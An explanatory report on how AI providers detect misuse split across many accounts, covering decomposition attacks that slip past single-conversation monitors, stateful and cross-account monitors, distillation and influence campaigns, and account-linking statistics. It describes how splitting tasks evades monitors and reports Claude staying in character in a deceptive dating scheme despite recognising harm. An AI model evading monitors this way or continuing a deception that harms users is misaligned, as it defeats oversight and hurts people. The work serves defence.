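# Detecting AI misuse spread across many accounts that each look harmless

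## What is misuse spread across accounts, and why do checks on single conversations miss it?

Misuse is spread across accounts when one person or organisation uses many accounts on an AI service for a harmful project that no single conversation reveals. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, check conversations for signs of fraud, hacking, propaganda and weapons work. Most of these checks cover one request or one conversation at a time. Someone who splits a project into small enough parts across accounts can therefore finish it without sending a message that a check would stop.

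The provider is the company that runs the model. The operator is whoever controls the accounts, under whatever names, and a campaign is the set of requests that serve one of the operator's purposes. Organised misuse in general is well documented. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes influence operations, scams and covert copying of models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

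### How a provider screens conversations

A monitor is a program that reads a conversation and scores how likely the conversation is to be harmful. Often the monitor is a language model trained or instructed to recognise one kind of harm, in which case developers call it a classifier. The provider sets a threshold, and conversations that score below it continue without interruption.

Companies respond differently when activity crosses the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, stop the reply in a narrow set of cases, warn the user, or close the account if the violations are severe. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained reviewers who read flagged material in context before the company imposes a penalty. If they find a serious offence, the company may ban the account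 and the user's other accounts. At Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, authorised employees likewise confirm or correct what the software flagged.

Recall and false-positive rate describe how well a monitor performs. Suppose 1,000 conversations include 10 harmful ones, and the monitor flags 8 of the harmful ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful conversations it catches, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags, is 99 out of 990, or 10%. Lowering the threshold for flagging a conversation raises both rates. The monitor might catch a ninth harmful conversation but also flag 200 more harmless ones. Changing the threshold doesn't improve the monitor's ability to tell harmful conversations from harmless ones.

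Checks on single conversations work well against open requests for something forbidden. Anthropic reports that its first "constitutional classifiers", which it trained on examples generated from written rules, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's safeguards, but it still has to ask for the forbidden thing in some form, so a monitor has something to detect.

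### Two ways to stay under the threshold

In a split task, the operator divides a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable and combines the answers elsewhere. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) take an example from an OpenAI threat report, in which people seek remote jobs under false identities. One account might ask for a cover letter, another for a CV and another for practice answers to interview questions. Genuine job seekers ask for all of these every day, and the operator assembles the fraudulent application outside the conversations.

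In a volume campaign, each output is usable without being combined with the others. Suppose an operator wants a town to look opposed to a new road. Two hundred accounts each ask for ten short comments on the road in the voice of a local resident, and the operator posts the 2,000 results under invented names. Each comment is legitimate when taken alone, since real residents also want help with a letter to the council. The deception comes from the number of comments and their common source. Spam works the same way, as does covert distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model against that company's terms. Each distillation request may be an ordinary question about mathematics or programming. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give a simpler example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a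 website may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

Embeddings can show how the fake applicant's requests differ from the fake residents'. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If one request for a resident's comment has the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and another has (0.8, 0.2), the distance between them is about 0.14. A request for a cover letter at (0.1, 0.9) is about 1.13 from the first. Requests in a volume campaign tend to cluster like the two comment requests, while the parts of a split task can be far apart, each surrounded by harmless requests on its own subject.

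Brown and colleagues saw this second pattern in how the open model Llama-3-8B represents prompts internally. Jailbreak prompts fell near questions that guarded models refuse, while the parts of split tasks fell mostly among questions that models answer freely. The more parts a task was split into, the more harmless those parts looked.

### Why a lower threshold does not help

Making the monitor stricter does not solve the problem, because a monitor that sees only the text must give the same text the same score, whoever sent it. If the fake applicant and a real one send the same request for a cover letter, any threshold that blocks one blocks the other. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better classification of the current request alone cannot resolve this ambiguity.

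A monitor that checks pieces one at a time can't stop many tasks without also refusing many ordinary users. Sun and colleagues built 91 test tasks that together need 365 pieces, about four per task. If the monitor blocks each piece independently with probability *p*, all four get through with probability (1 − *p*)⁴. Sun and colleagues treat 1% as the highest acceptable refusal rate for ordinary users who send the same requests. At that rate, the operator still gets all four pieces 96% of the time. To stop even half of the tasks, the provider would have to refuse about 16% of these requests, even when ordinary users send them. That figure assumes the operator never retries a blocked request. A campaign that relies on volume is hurt even less, because an operator who loses 16% of 2,000 comments still has 1,680.

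Anthropic tried a very low threshold when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, deliberately blocking almost all questions about biology and passing them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a finer line was hard to draw because makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of research on toxic parts of snake venom. By August the company had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%, which means most of the blocked requests were ones Anthropic was willing to answer once it could identify them.

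Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions that triggered any safeguard at under 5%, but that average doesn't reflect the experience of a biologist for whom nearly every session did. Programmers had similar trouble with a stricter cybersecurity classifier, introduced in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The founder of a company that routes requests to AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of such interruptions. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promised some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with its September update.

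Attackers and defenders do some of the same security work, and Anthropic holds that context, meaning who is doing the work and with what authorisation, separates the legitimate cases from the harmful ones. Anthropic now applies that reasoning to its releases. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two versions, one with strong safeguards for everybody and one for organisations that apply for access to do cybersecurity or biomedical work. Knowing who the user is lets a provider distinguish cases that no threshold on the text could separate. The provider lacks that knowledge when a campaign is spread over many accounts.

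### One account, linked accounts, unlinked accounts

How much the provider can learn about the user depends on how the operator has distributed the requests.

If a campaign runs through one account over many sessions, all the evidence is in that account's history, which the provider only has to keep and read. Sumers and colleagues describe how Anthropic does this for sessions in which Claude operates a computer. A model condenses each interaction into a short summary, then reads hundreds of a user's summaries together and writes a report on the overall pattern, with references that a human reviewer can check. A click farm is easy to recognise in such a report, although no single click is suspicious.

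An operator with many accounts may leave visible links between them. The accounts of the fake residents might share a payment card, or start and stop sending requests at the same minutes. Account linking means inferring from such shared details or behaviour that several accounts have one operator. Security researchers use the term Sybil accounts for accounts that one operator holds and presents as different users. Once the provider has linked the accounts, it can read their histories as if they belonged to one user. Linking relies on evidence about the accounts, and the wording of the requests may add nothing to it. This evidence can also mislead, since colleagues in one office share a network and may share a card.

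When no visible link connects the accounts, the provider has only the requests and its overall traffic patterns as evidence. A single-conversation monitor can't help, because it has no information about other users. A cross-account monitor, which combines evidence from conversations in different accounts, could detect that two hundred apparent strangers want similar comments about the same road. That similarity alone would not show whether the accounts belong to one operator or to two hundred angry residents.

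Sun and colleagues distinguish between a "linkable group", which is a set of requests that the provider can associate with one another, and an "access coalition", which is a party that can combine all the answers it receives. The two may not match, because one coalition's requests can be spread across many groups, and one group can contain requests from several unrelated people. The provider can observe only the groups, but the success of a split task depends on the coalition.

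### An early test with one identifiable user

Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how well a provider could catch a split task in the most favourable of these situations, when every request comes from one identifiable user. They found the existing test sets unsuitable. Many questions were so easy that a weak open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, could answer them, so a person with such a model would have no need to deceive a provider. Other questions did not need to be split because the provider's model would answer them when asked directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a well-known test set on hazardous knowledge.

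The researchers' own test, *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, therefore has two main criteria: weak models must fail the question, and strong models with safety training must refuse it. (A "stateful" defence is one with memory.) They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into more dangerous ones. They kept a question only if Claude refused it, weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs, and several capable and more compliant models agreed on the answer, which they used as a stand-in for correctness. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions survived, along with some on cybersecurity.

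The criteria make it possible to measure what a guarded model adds to an attacker's abilities. Brown and colleagues call this misuse uplift and define it as

Δ = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak),

where *r*(attack) is the share of harmful tasks that an attacker completes with the strong model's help and *r*(weak) is the share that the weak model completes alone. By this measure, splitting tasks worked.

The researchers scored the monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. Llama Guard, a ready-made classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on single parts of split tasks. Training it on a fifth of the test's own prompts raised that to 0.76, compared with 0.89 when the same method was used on jailbreak prompts. Training on the test's own prompts favors the defender, who in practice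 would not have samples from the campaign they are looking for.

Brown and colleagues then added memory to the monitors. For each user, the system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of 10 to 400, and a model read them together before judging the user. Llama Guard's score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while the score for Llama-3-70B, a larger general-purpose model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Memory seems to help mainly when the model is capable enough to recognize what the prompts mean in combination. Even so, every classifier's false-positive rate rose considerably when harmful requests made up only a small part of a user's history. The users were also artificial, assembled by drawing prompts at random, so the figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting results on live traffic.

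A model may detect attacks spread across sessions better when it reads selected fragments than when it reads everything. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) reports a test in which a model read the complete log of many sessions at once. The model lost about half its recall on attacks that left no trace in any single session, although the log fitted easily within its context window. The same model did better when it read only 50 selected fragments. This is only a first indication, because each part of the test had 54 scenarios and the test used a single family of models.

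Brown and colleagues' buffer depends on a stable account or another identifier that links a user's sessions. They acknowledge that an operator could rotate between accounts, but reply that new accounts cost money and take effort, that providers could ask for stronger proof of identity or payment, and that the switching may itself look unusual. These obstacles are plausible, but the benchmark tests none of them. A later experiment, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), grouped related conversations without such an identifier. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, its monitor reached a recall of 65.8% at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% recall for the best single-conversation monitor.

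## Which campaigns have AI companies caught, and what gave them away?

Brown and colleagues tested their monitors on artificial users. The main evidence on real campaigns comes from threat reports, in which providers describe accounts they have banned. The largest campaigns in these reports, by number of requests, are attempts to copy a model.

### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of covertly training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and its answer. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. AI companies routinely distil their own models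 into smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic says these laboratories broke its terms of service to distil a model that it does not sell in China.

A single request in these campaigns could look ordinary. Anthropic gives an example, similar to prompts it had seen, that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with real data and complete reasoning. The purpose became clear when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

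Anthropic also found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests, which suggested that a program was dividing one workload among them. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation.

Shared cards and timing can show that accounts belong together, but not who runs them. To identify the operators, Anthropic relied largely on request metadata, the technical information sent with each request. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

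Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers may also switch quickly, so a fast switch is more useful as evidence about accounts the provider has already linked than for finding those accounts.

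### How proxy resellers work

The laboratories generally reached Claude through proxy resellers, also called "transfer stations", which sell access through the many accounts they hold. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. They also use stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a program as a paying customer's.

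Customers send requests to the reseller, which forwards them through one of its accounts and returns the answers. The provider sees the account details and network address of the reseller or a theft victim. It learns about the person behind the request only from the request itself. If the provider bans an account, the reseller uses another. One network in the February disclosure ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

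A monitor that reads only an account's history can also mistake a reseller's many customers for one user. Anthropic investigated an account that had produced a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, only one of whom had worked on the application. Anthropic traced the reseller's logins to proxies also used by a group of accounts it had already banned.

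Stolen keys cause a different error, in which the provider attributes the thief's requests to the key's owner. A French-speaking activist hacker attacked European political parties and media organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and the hacker's traffic blended in with the owners'. Attackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks.

Some resellers save their customers' exchanges with Claude and sell them as training data. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company SenseTime used transcripts bought from such vendors, and that MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. MiniMax's service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own, which led Anthropic to conclude that the service was meant to collect training data. The resellers' customers may only want the answers. A monitor can't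 recognise distillation in their conversations, because the copying happens after Claude has replied.

### Seven laboratories, and China's response

By September 2026, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The largest came from operators affiliated with Alibaba and exceeded 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, and the operators added the same instruction to each request.

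Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, which had used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide their origin. Alibaba's traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the labs probably used the same reseller.

Anthropic had given quite different figures in a June letter to US senators, reporting 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Growth alone could explain the difference of about 122 million exchanges only if the campaign ran close to its peak for weeks, because that many exchanges would take at least 41 days at 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

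The number of requests per account varied widely. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, each account averaged about 850 requests a day, a lot even for a busy programmer. Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days, or about 13 a day per account. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, or fewer than six a day per account. These averages may hide uneven use, and resellers may have sent other customers' requests through the same accounts. Still, a daily request limit that would stop Alibaba's accounts would miss accounts used at Moonshot's average rate.

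The content of Moonshot's requests would also have been hard to distinguish from ordinary use, because they came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. Moonshot forwarded their questions to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic doesn't say which signal first exposed this traffic. It says it generally finds reseller accounts through metadata and irregular activity, then tries to identify the organisation behind them so it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity.

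Alibaba had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when it published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) in June. In the article, Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic accused SenseTime itself in September.

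China's Ministry of Commerce rejected similar allegations from US government agencies on 9 September, the day before Anthropic published its report. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that US companies also use. This defence of distillation doesn't answer the accusation that the laboratories used fraudulent accounts.

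Outsiders can do little to settle the matter because Anthropic has described the metadata but not published it. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it accuses, and in its February disclosure it used the campaigns to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. It says that industry partners confirmed some of the February findings. On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). That accusation adds some support, although OpenAI also competes with Moonshot.

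### Hacking campaigns divided among agents

Hackers can have an AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, split up their work. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, the company had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

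One group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent split network scouting and the work after a break-in among many other agents running in parallel. The group saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions so that later sessions could continue the campaign. Other members looked for flaws in security products or developed malware.

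A session spent analysing a security product could pass for legitimate research. But the separate lines of work shared tools, infrastructure and campaign records, which gave investigators who could see all of them evidence of a single operation. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and added monitoring for related activity. It doesn't say how many accounts there were or how long the group had been active before anyone noticed.

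### A dating service staffed by Claude

In the fraud case that Anthropic calls GTG-15001, a Chinese app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them. The studio advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, with Claude writing about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person. The studio also hired real people for video calls and other proof that the profiles were genuine, and mixed in about one of them for every three AI personas.

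Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play with an AI companion, which many people use knowingly. No single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including ones where users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, but Claude stayed in character.

Other evidence was more revealing. The studio's developer documents described an interface that appeared only while an app store was reviewing the app. The studio had also varied its apps' code to defeat the checks that stores use to link related apps.

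The studio got much of its access to Claude through Chinese resellers and many throwaway organisations, which are customer accounts registered as if they belonged to separate businesses. Anthropic banned these accounts and those held directly by the studio's employees. It doesn't say what first led it to the studio, but it says that most of the accounts had ties to reseller networks and that its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. Those checks can stop a campaign without detecting the fraud itself. Anthropic also passed information to Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose models the studio had used.

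### Influence operations, from inside and outside the accounts

Running many fake people on social media doesn't require many accounts with an AI provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes one customer who used Claude to run more than 100 social media bots for paying clients. Claude decided when each bot should comment, like or share a post. Among other methods, the company's investigators used Clio, a tool that groups similar conversations and has also exposed an automated spam network.

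For five of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, Anthropic removed only one Claude account each. One of these accounts belonged to a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X. The sites' public activity gave them away when they published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another on 11 September 2025. Shared hosting let investigators connect the sites to one operator.

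One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a political party. The operator's program always asked for batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, an average of three to four per account. No account needed to be especially busy, but the requests had the same format in all of them. Anthropic found the operation through an internal investigation and banned the accounts. It also built detectors for the operation's patterns of behaviour because it expected the operator to return.

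Anthropic also linked accounts that shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. They belonged to an operation aligned with the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operation's members used a shared AI agent platform on which every workspace followed the same playbook, and they repeatedly wrote "per our contract" and referred to the group's leaders. Anthropic identified at least four participants as employees of the group's media outlets. It could not establish how centrally the operation was directed, so it had stronger evidence of a common organisation than of a single operator.

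OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places requests to translate text, change code or create a website in a "gray zone". Signals from outside the text can help with such ambiguous requests. In OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025), a small network of accounts wrote prompts in Chinese and was active mostly during business hours in mainland China. Millions of innocent people are active at the same hours, so timing can support a link between accounts but can't establish one.

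OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one. Both used virtual private networks, which conceal a user's location, to reach ChatGPT. Much of the evidence about the Russian operation came from its accounts, because the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says that these reports described a supposed research centre in Latin America, which the operators appeared to control through an invented person.

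The reports also contained boasts that gave OpenAI leads but could be verified only with outside evidence. The operators claimed to have sent Peruvian schools a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, but also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

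In the Iranian case, the accounts contained articles and pitches to editors under seven false names. OpenAI searched for those names and found nearly 100 published articles, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026 in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. The same accounts produced batches of social media comments that attracted little attention. OpenAI banned the accounts in both cases and informed the authorities, but it could not identify who was behind the Iranian operation.

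Outside evidence mattered even more in a Russian case that OpenAI had published in August. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a cluster of accounts originating in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community based in Israel. OpenAI examined 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were real academic work attributed to the wrong authors. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the site also listed experts who had died before the institute was founded.

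The institute denied being a fake and said that other people's use of its name or publications doesn't prove it worked with them. This is a reasonable objection to part of the case. False bylines are good evidence that the institute misled its readers, but they don't show who controlled the ChatGPT accounts.

### What published cases leave out

Threat reports contain only campaigns that someone caught and a company chose to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. It chose the cases in its 2025 report because they illustrated emerging trends. Neither report can show what share of campaigns Anthropic missed.

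The selection also distorts which signals appear to work. Suppose operators run 100 campaigns in a year, and half use shared payment cards. A provider that looks for shared cards might catch 40 of those 50 campaigns and only two of the others. Shared cards would then appear in 40 of its 42 published cases, or 95%, although only half of all campaigns used them. Readers of the reports couldn't know about the 58 campaigns the provider missed.

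Tips from outside show some of what a provider had not yet found. Anthropic began investigating a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a Kenyan customer who generated political tweets in batches of exactly 50. Meta, the owner of Facebook, helped OpenAI with a Chinese operation described in OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025). These organisations could see activity on social media or another AI service that the provider could not.

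The table compares the main cases. Where the time to detection is unknown, the last column instead gives the period of activity the company reported, if any.

| Case | Accounts with the AI provider | Revealing signal | Time to detection, or known period of activity |
|---|---:|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February 2026 disclosure | About 24,000 | Repetitive prompts, metadata; shared payments and timing for DeepSeek | MiniMax: before release of the model in training; others unknown |
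| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in the first pool; 25,000 in the June letter | First signal unknown; same added instruction in each request | Unknown; active May–July 2026 in the September count |
| Moonshot's relayed customer requests | 5,380 | First signal unknown; accounts belonged to a reseller network | Unknown; figures cover ten days |
| Reseller used for the orthopoxvirus application | 1, with more than a dozen customers | Proxies shared with banned accounts | Unknown; heavy use over several days |
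| Hacktivist using stolen keys | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; active for a month |
| Dating apps | Unknown | First signal unknown; most accounts had ties to reseller networks | Unknown; figures cover two weeks |
| Bangladeshi fake news | 29 | First signal unknown; identical batch format | Unknown |
| Iranian opposition network | Unknown; at least four people | Shared agent platform and playbook | Unknown |
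| Kenyan political tweets | 1 | Tip from OpenAI | Unknown |
| Russian research centre | A cluster | First signal unknown; internal reports and matching press stories | Unknown |
| Iranian false bylines | A cluster | First signal unknown; names matched published articles | Unknown; articles appeared over about 15 months |

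## How can separate accounts be traced to one operator?

In many of these cases, investigators linked the accounts through a shared feature, such as a payment card, a batch format or a set of proxies. To do this systematically, a provider has to collect such overlaps and judge how strongly each one suggests a common operator.

Evidence that one operator runs several accounts can come from account details, such as the payment card, network address, device, email address and sign-up time. It can also come from behaviour, such as when the accounts are active, which prompt templates they reuse and how quickly they switch to a new model. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, but its February 2026 disclosure doesn't explain how the tools weigh this evidence. Most published methods come from research on social media, where the problem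 has been studied for more than a decade.

### Weighing a shared card

An overlap between accounts is stronger evidence of a single operator when it is rare among accounts with different operators. Two accounts paying with the same card is stronger evidence than both using Gmail, because millions of unrelated people use Gmail and few strangers share a card. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of this evidence. It is the share of one-operator pairs of accounts that have the overlap, divided by the share of different-operator pairs that have it. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of pairs with one operator share a card, but only one in 500,000 of the other pairs do. The likelihood ratio of a shared card is then 0.1 ÷ 0.000002, or 50,000.

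The provider also needs the prior odds that two accounts picked at random have the same operator. A service with a million accounts has about 500 billion possible pairs. If one operator holds 1,000 of the accounts and everyone else holds one, about 500,000 pairs share an operator, so the prior odds are about 1 to 1,000,000. The provider then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent piece of evidence.

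A shared card raises the odds to 50,000 ÷ 1,000,000, or 1 to 20. Even with the same card, the two accounts probably belong to different people. Suppose they also signed up in the same minute, which has a likelihood ratio of 300:

(1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 50,000 × 300 = 15.

The odds are now 15 to 1 in favour of a common operator, a probability of about 94%.

This multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent, and they may not be. An office manager might buy accounts for the whole staff with one card and register them one after another. Many of the innocent pairs of accounts that share a card would then also have been created in the same minute.

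Suppose 30% of pairs with one operator signed up in the same minute, compared with 0.1% of all other pairs. That gives the ratio of 300. But if the figure is 15% among pairs that share a card but have different operators, the sign-up time multiplies the odds by only 0.30 ÷ 0.15, or 2, once the provider knows about the card. The odds are then 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. A provider that multiplied by 300 would be 94% confident in links that are wrong ten times out of eleven. It can avoid this error by measuring the sign-up ratio only among pairs that share a card.

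### From pairs to groups

A provider can't examine 500 billion pairs in detail, so it compares only accounts that share something fairly rare. It then draws a graph in which each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts if the evidence that one operator runs both passes a threshold. The simplest method groups two accounts whenever a path of lines connects them, and each resulting group is called a connected component. If A shares a card with B, and B shares a device with C, all three are in one group, although A and C have nothing in common.

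This rule helps when an operator has varied the account details, but a single false line can merge two unrelated groups. The provider can instead look for dense groups, in which most members have lines to most of the others. A chain of 50 accounts needs only 49 lines, while a group of 50 in which every pair is linked has 1,225. Reviewers then examine the group's activity to decide whether it has one operator and whether that operator is doing anything wrong, since people and companies can have good reasons to hold several accounts.

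### Accounts that acted in step on Facebook

Facebook was using automated versions of this approach by 2013. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that looked for fraudulent Likes, which make a Facebook Page appear more popular than it is. The system searched for groups of at least *n* users who had all Liked the same *m* Pages, and had Liked each Page within a set period. The period could differ between Pages, so a group that promoted one Page in January and another in July could still match. A looser version also caught users who had Liked most, but not all, of the Pages during those periods.

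Such a rule limits how much a group can do, however many accounts it has. Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with limits of 20 users, five Pages and one week, which are not Facebook's real settings. An operator with 1,000 accounts could use all of them to Like four Pages, but if 20 of those accounts then Liked a fifth Page within a week, they would match the pattern. The operator would have to stay below 20 Likes a week on every further Page, so extra accounts would add little.

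Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught and found that the Likes in every group came from deception. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. In 13, malicious browser extensions had used real people's accounts, and the other four involved other malware, stolen passwords or tricks. Facebook removed some of the accounts' recent Likes and stopped them from Liking Pages for a month. The shared behaviour was good evidence that someone had manipulated the accounts, but it didn't show that their owners had taken part.

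CopyCatch relied on users being able to Like a Page only once. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the approach to actions users can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Its system, SynchroTrap, matches two actions if they involve the same object, like a network address or a followed account, and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour.

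SynchroTrap then computes the Jaccard similarity of two accounts, which is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions, counting each match once. If two accounts each upload ten photos and eight of the uploads match, their similarity is 8 ÷ (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. The system links pairs above a threshold and treats each connected component as a group. Facebook's security team discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts, because nearly all the accounts in larger groups were malicious.

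In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with more than 2 million accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The security team inspected random samples and confirmed that more than 99% of those accounts were malicious. Facebook's other systems had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts SynchroTrap found, although two of the five features it covered previously had no dedicated system. The study doesn't show how many campaigns SynchroTrap missed, but its minimum campaign size alone would exclude many, such as the Bangladeshi fake-news operation, which had only 29 Claude accounts.

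Cao and colleagues think that attackers' accounts act at similar times for economic reasons. Attackers control a limited number of machines, and their customers want a certain number of followers or Likes by a deadline. A laboratory that needs training data before a product launch may be under similar pressure. Someone who splits a task into four requests isn't under that pressure, and four requests provide little timing data to compare.

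### The co-action method

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) turns these ideas into a general method that treats SynchroTrap and several other detectors as special cases. The investigator first guesses what coordinated accounts would have in common, such as the posts they share, and discards accounts with too little activity to compare. The investigator then represents each remaining account as a vector, a list of numbers recording how often it shared each post.

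The next step gives rare items more weight. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, multiply each count by

ln(1 + *N*/*n*),

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their weighted vectors **a** and **b**:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| |**b**|).

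It is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions.

An AI provider could use prompt templates as the items. Suppose that three of 1,000 accounts, A, B and C, have each used three templates once. All three used a popular template that 500 accounts use, which has a weight of ln 3, or about 1.1. A and B also used the same rare template, which only four accounts use and which has a weight of about 5.5. C used a different template that is just as rare. Each account's third template is one that 50 accounts use, with a weight of about 3.0, and neither of the other two accounts used it. Without weighting, the similarity is 0.67 between A and B and 0.33 between A and C. With weighting, the figures are 0.77 and 0.03, because a popular template is almost no help in identifying who uses it.

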